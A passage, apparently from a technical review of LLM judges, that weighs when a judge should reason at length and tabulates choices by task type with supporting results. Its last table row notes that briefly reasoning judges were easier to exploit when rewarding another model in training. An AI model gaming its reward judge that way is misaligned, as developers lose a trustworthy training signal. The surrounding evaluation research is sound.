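Here, shorter reasoning saved tokens without improving the results, which supports the view that ThinMQM's gains came mainly from the annotations and the procedure. But ranking documents is a different task from judging translations, so a direct test would train two translation judges on the same annotations, one with short traces and one with long traces that end in the same scores.

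Selecting a model's own short traces differs from penalising length in reinforcement learning because every selected trace has already produced a good result. Selection can still reward lucky guesses, so a developer should keep only cases that the judge gets right repeatedly.

### What a developer can justify now

Whether to limit, stop or skip the judge's reasoning depends mainly on the type of task, which is also the best-supported predictor of whether reasoning helps. In every case, the developer should compare verdicts given with and without reasoning on a few hundred labelled examples, and set any cap on reasoning length high enough that few of the reasoning traces from those examples reach it.

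| Task | Reasonable choice now | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing an answer with a reference | One-word verdict | Reasoning made the stronger judges in *SLMJury* less accurate on mathematics |
| Mathematics and code without a reference | Full reasoning with a loose cap | Judges gain most from reasoning here, and stopping rules remain untested on them |
| Ordinary chat | Immediate verdict | Reasoning gained Qwen3-4B about one point |
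| A large, varied stream of pairs | Rule based on task type, then a router if it does better | RACER nearly halved Qwen3-4B's cost for a small loss of accuracy |
| Safety | Written rubric before any added reasoning | The rubric gained Qwen3-4B 11 points and reasoning gained it fewer than 4 |
| Scoring passages one at a time | Direct score | Reasoning lowered the quality of pointwise rankings |
| Ranking a list with a reasoning model | Training on its own short, successful traces | A third fewer tokens at almost the same quality |
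| Marking translation errors | Training on expert annotations with short traces | Higher agreement with people and about 35 times fewer thinking tokens |
| Rewarding another model in training | Full reasoning until a training run shows that less is safe | Judges that reasoned briefly were easier to exploit |
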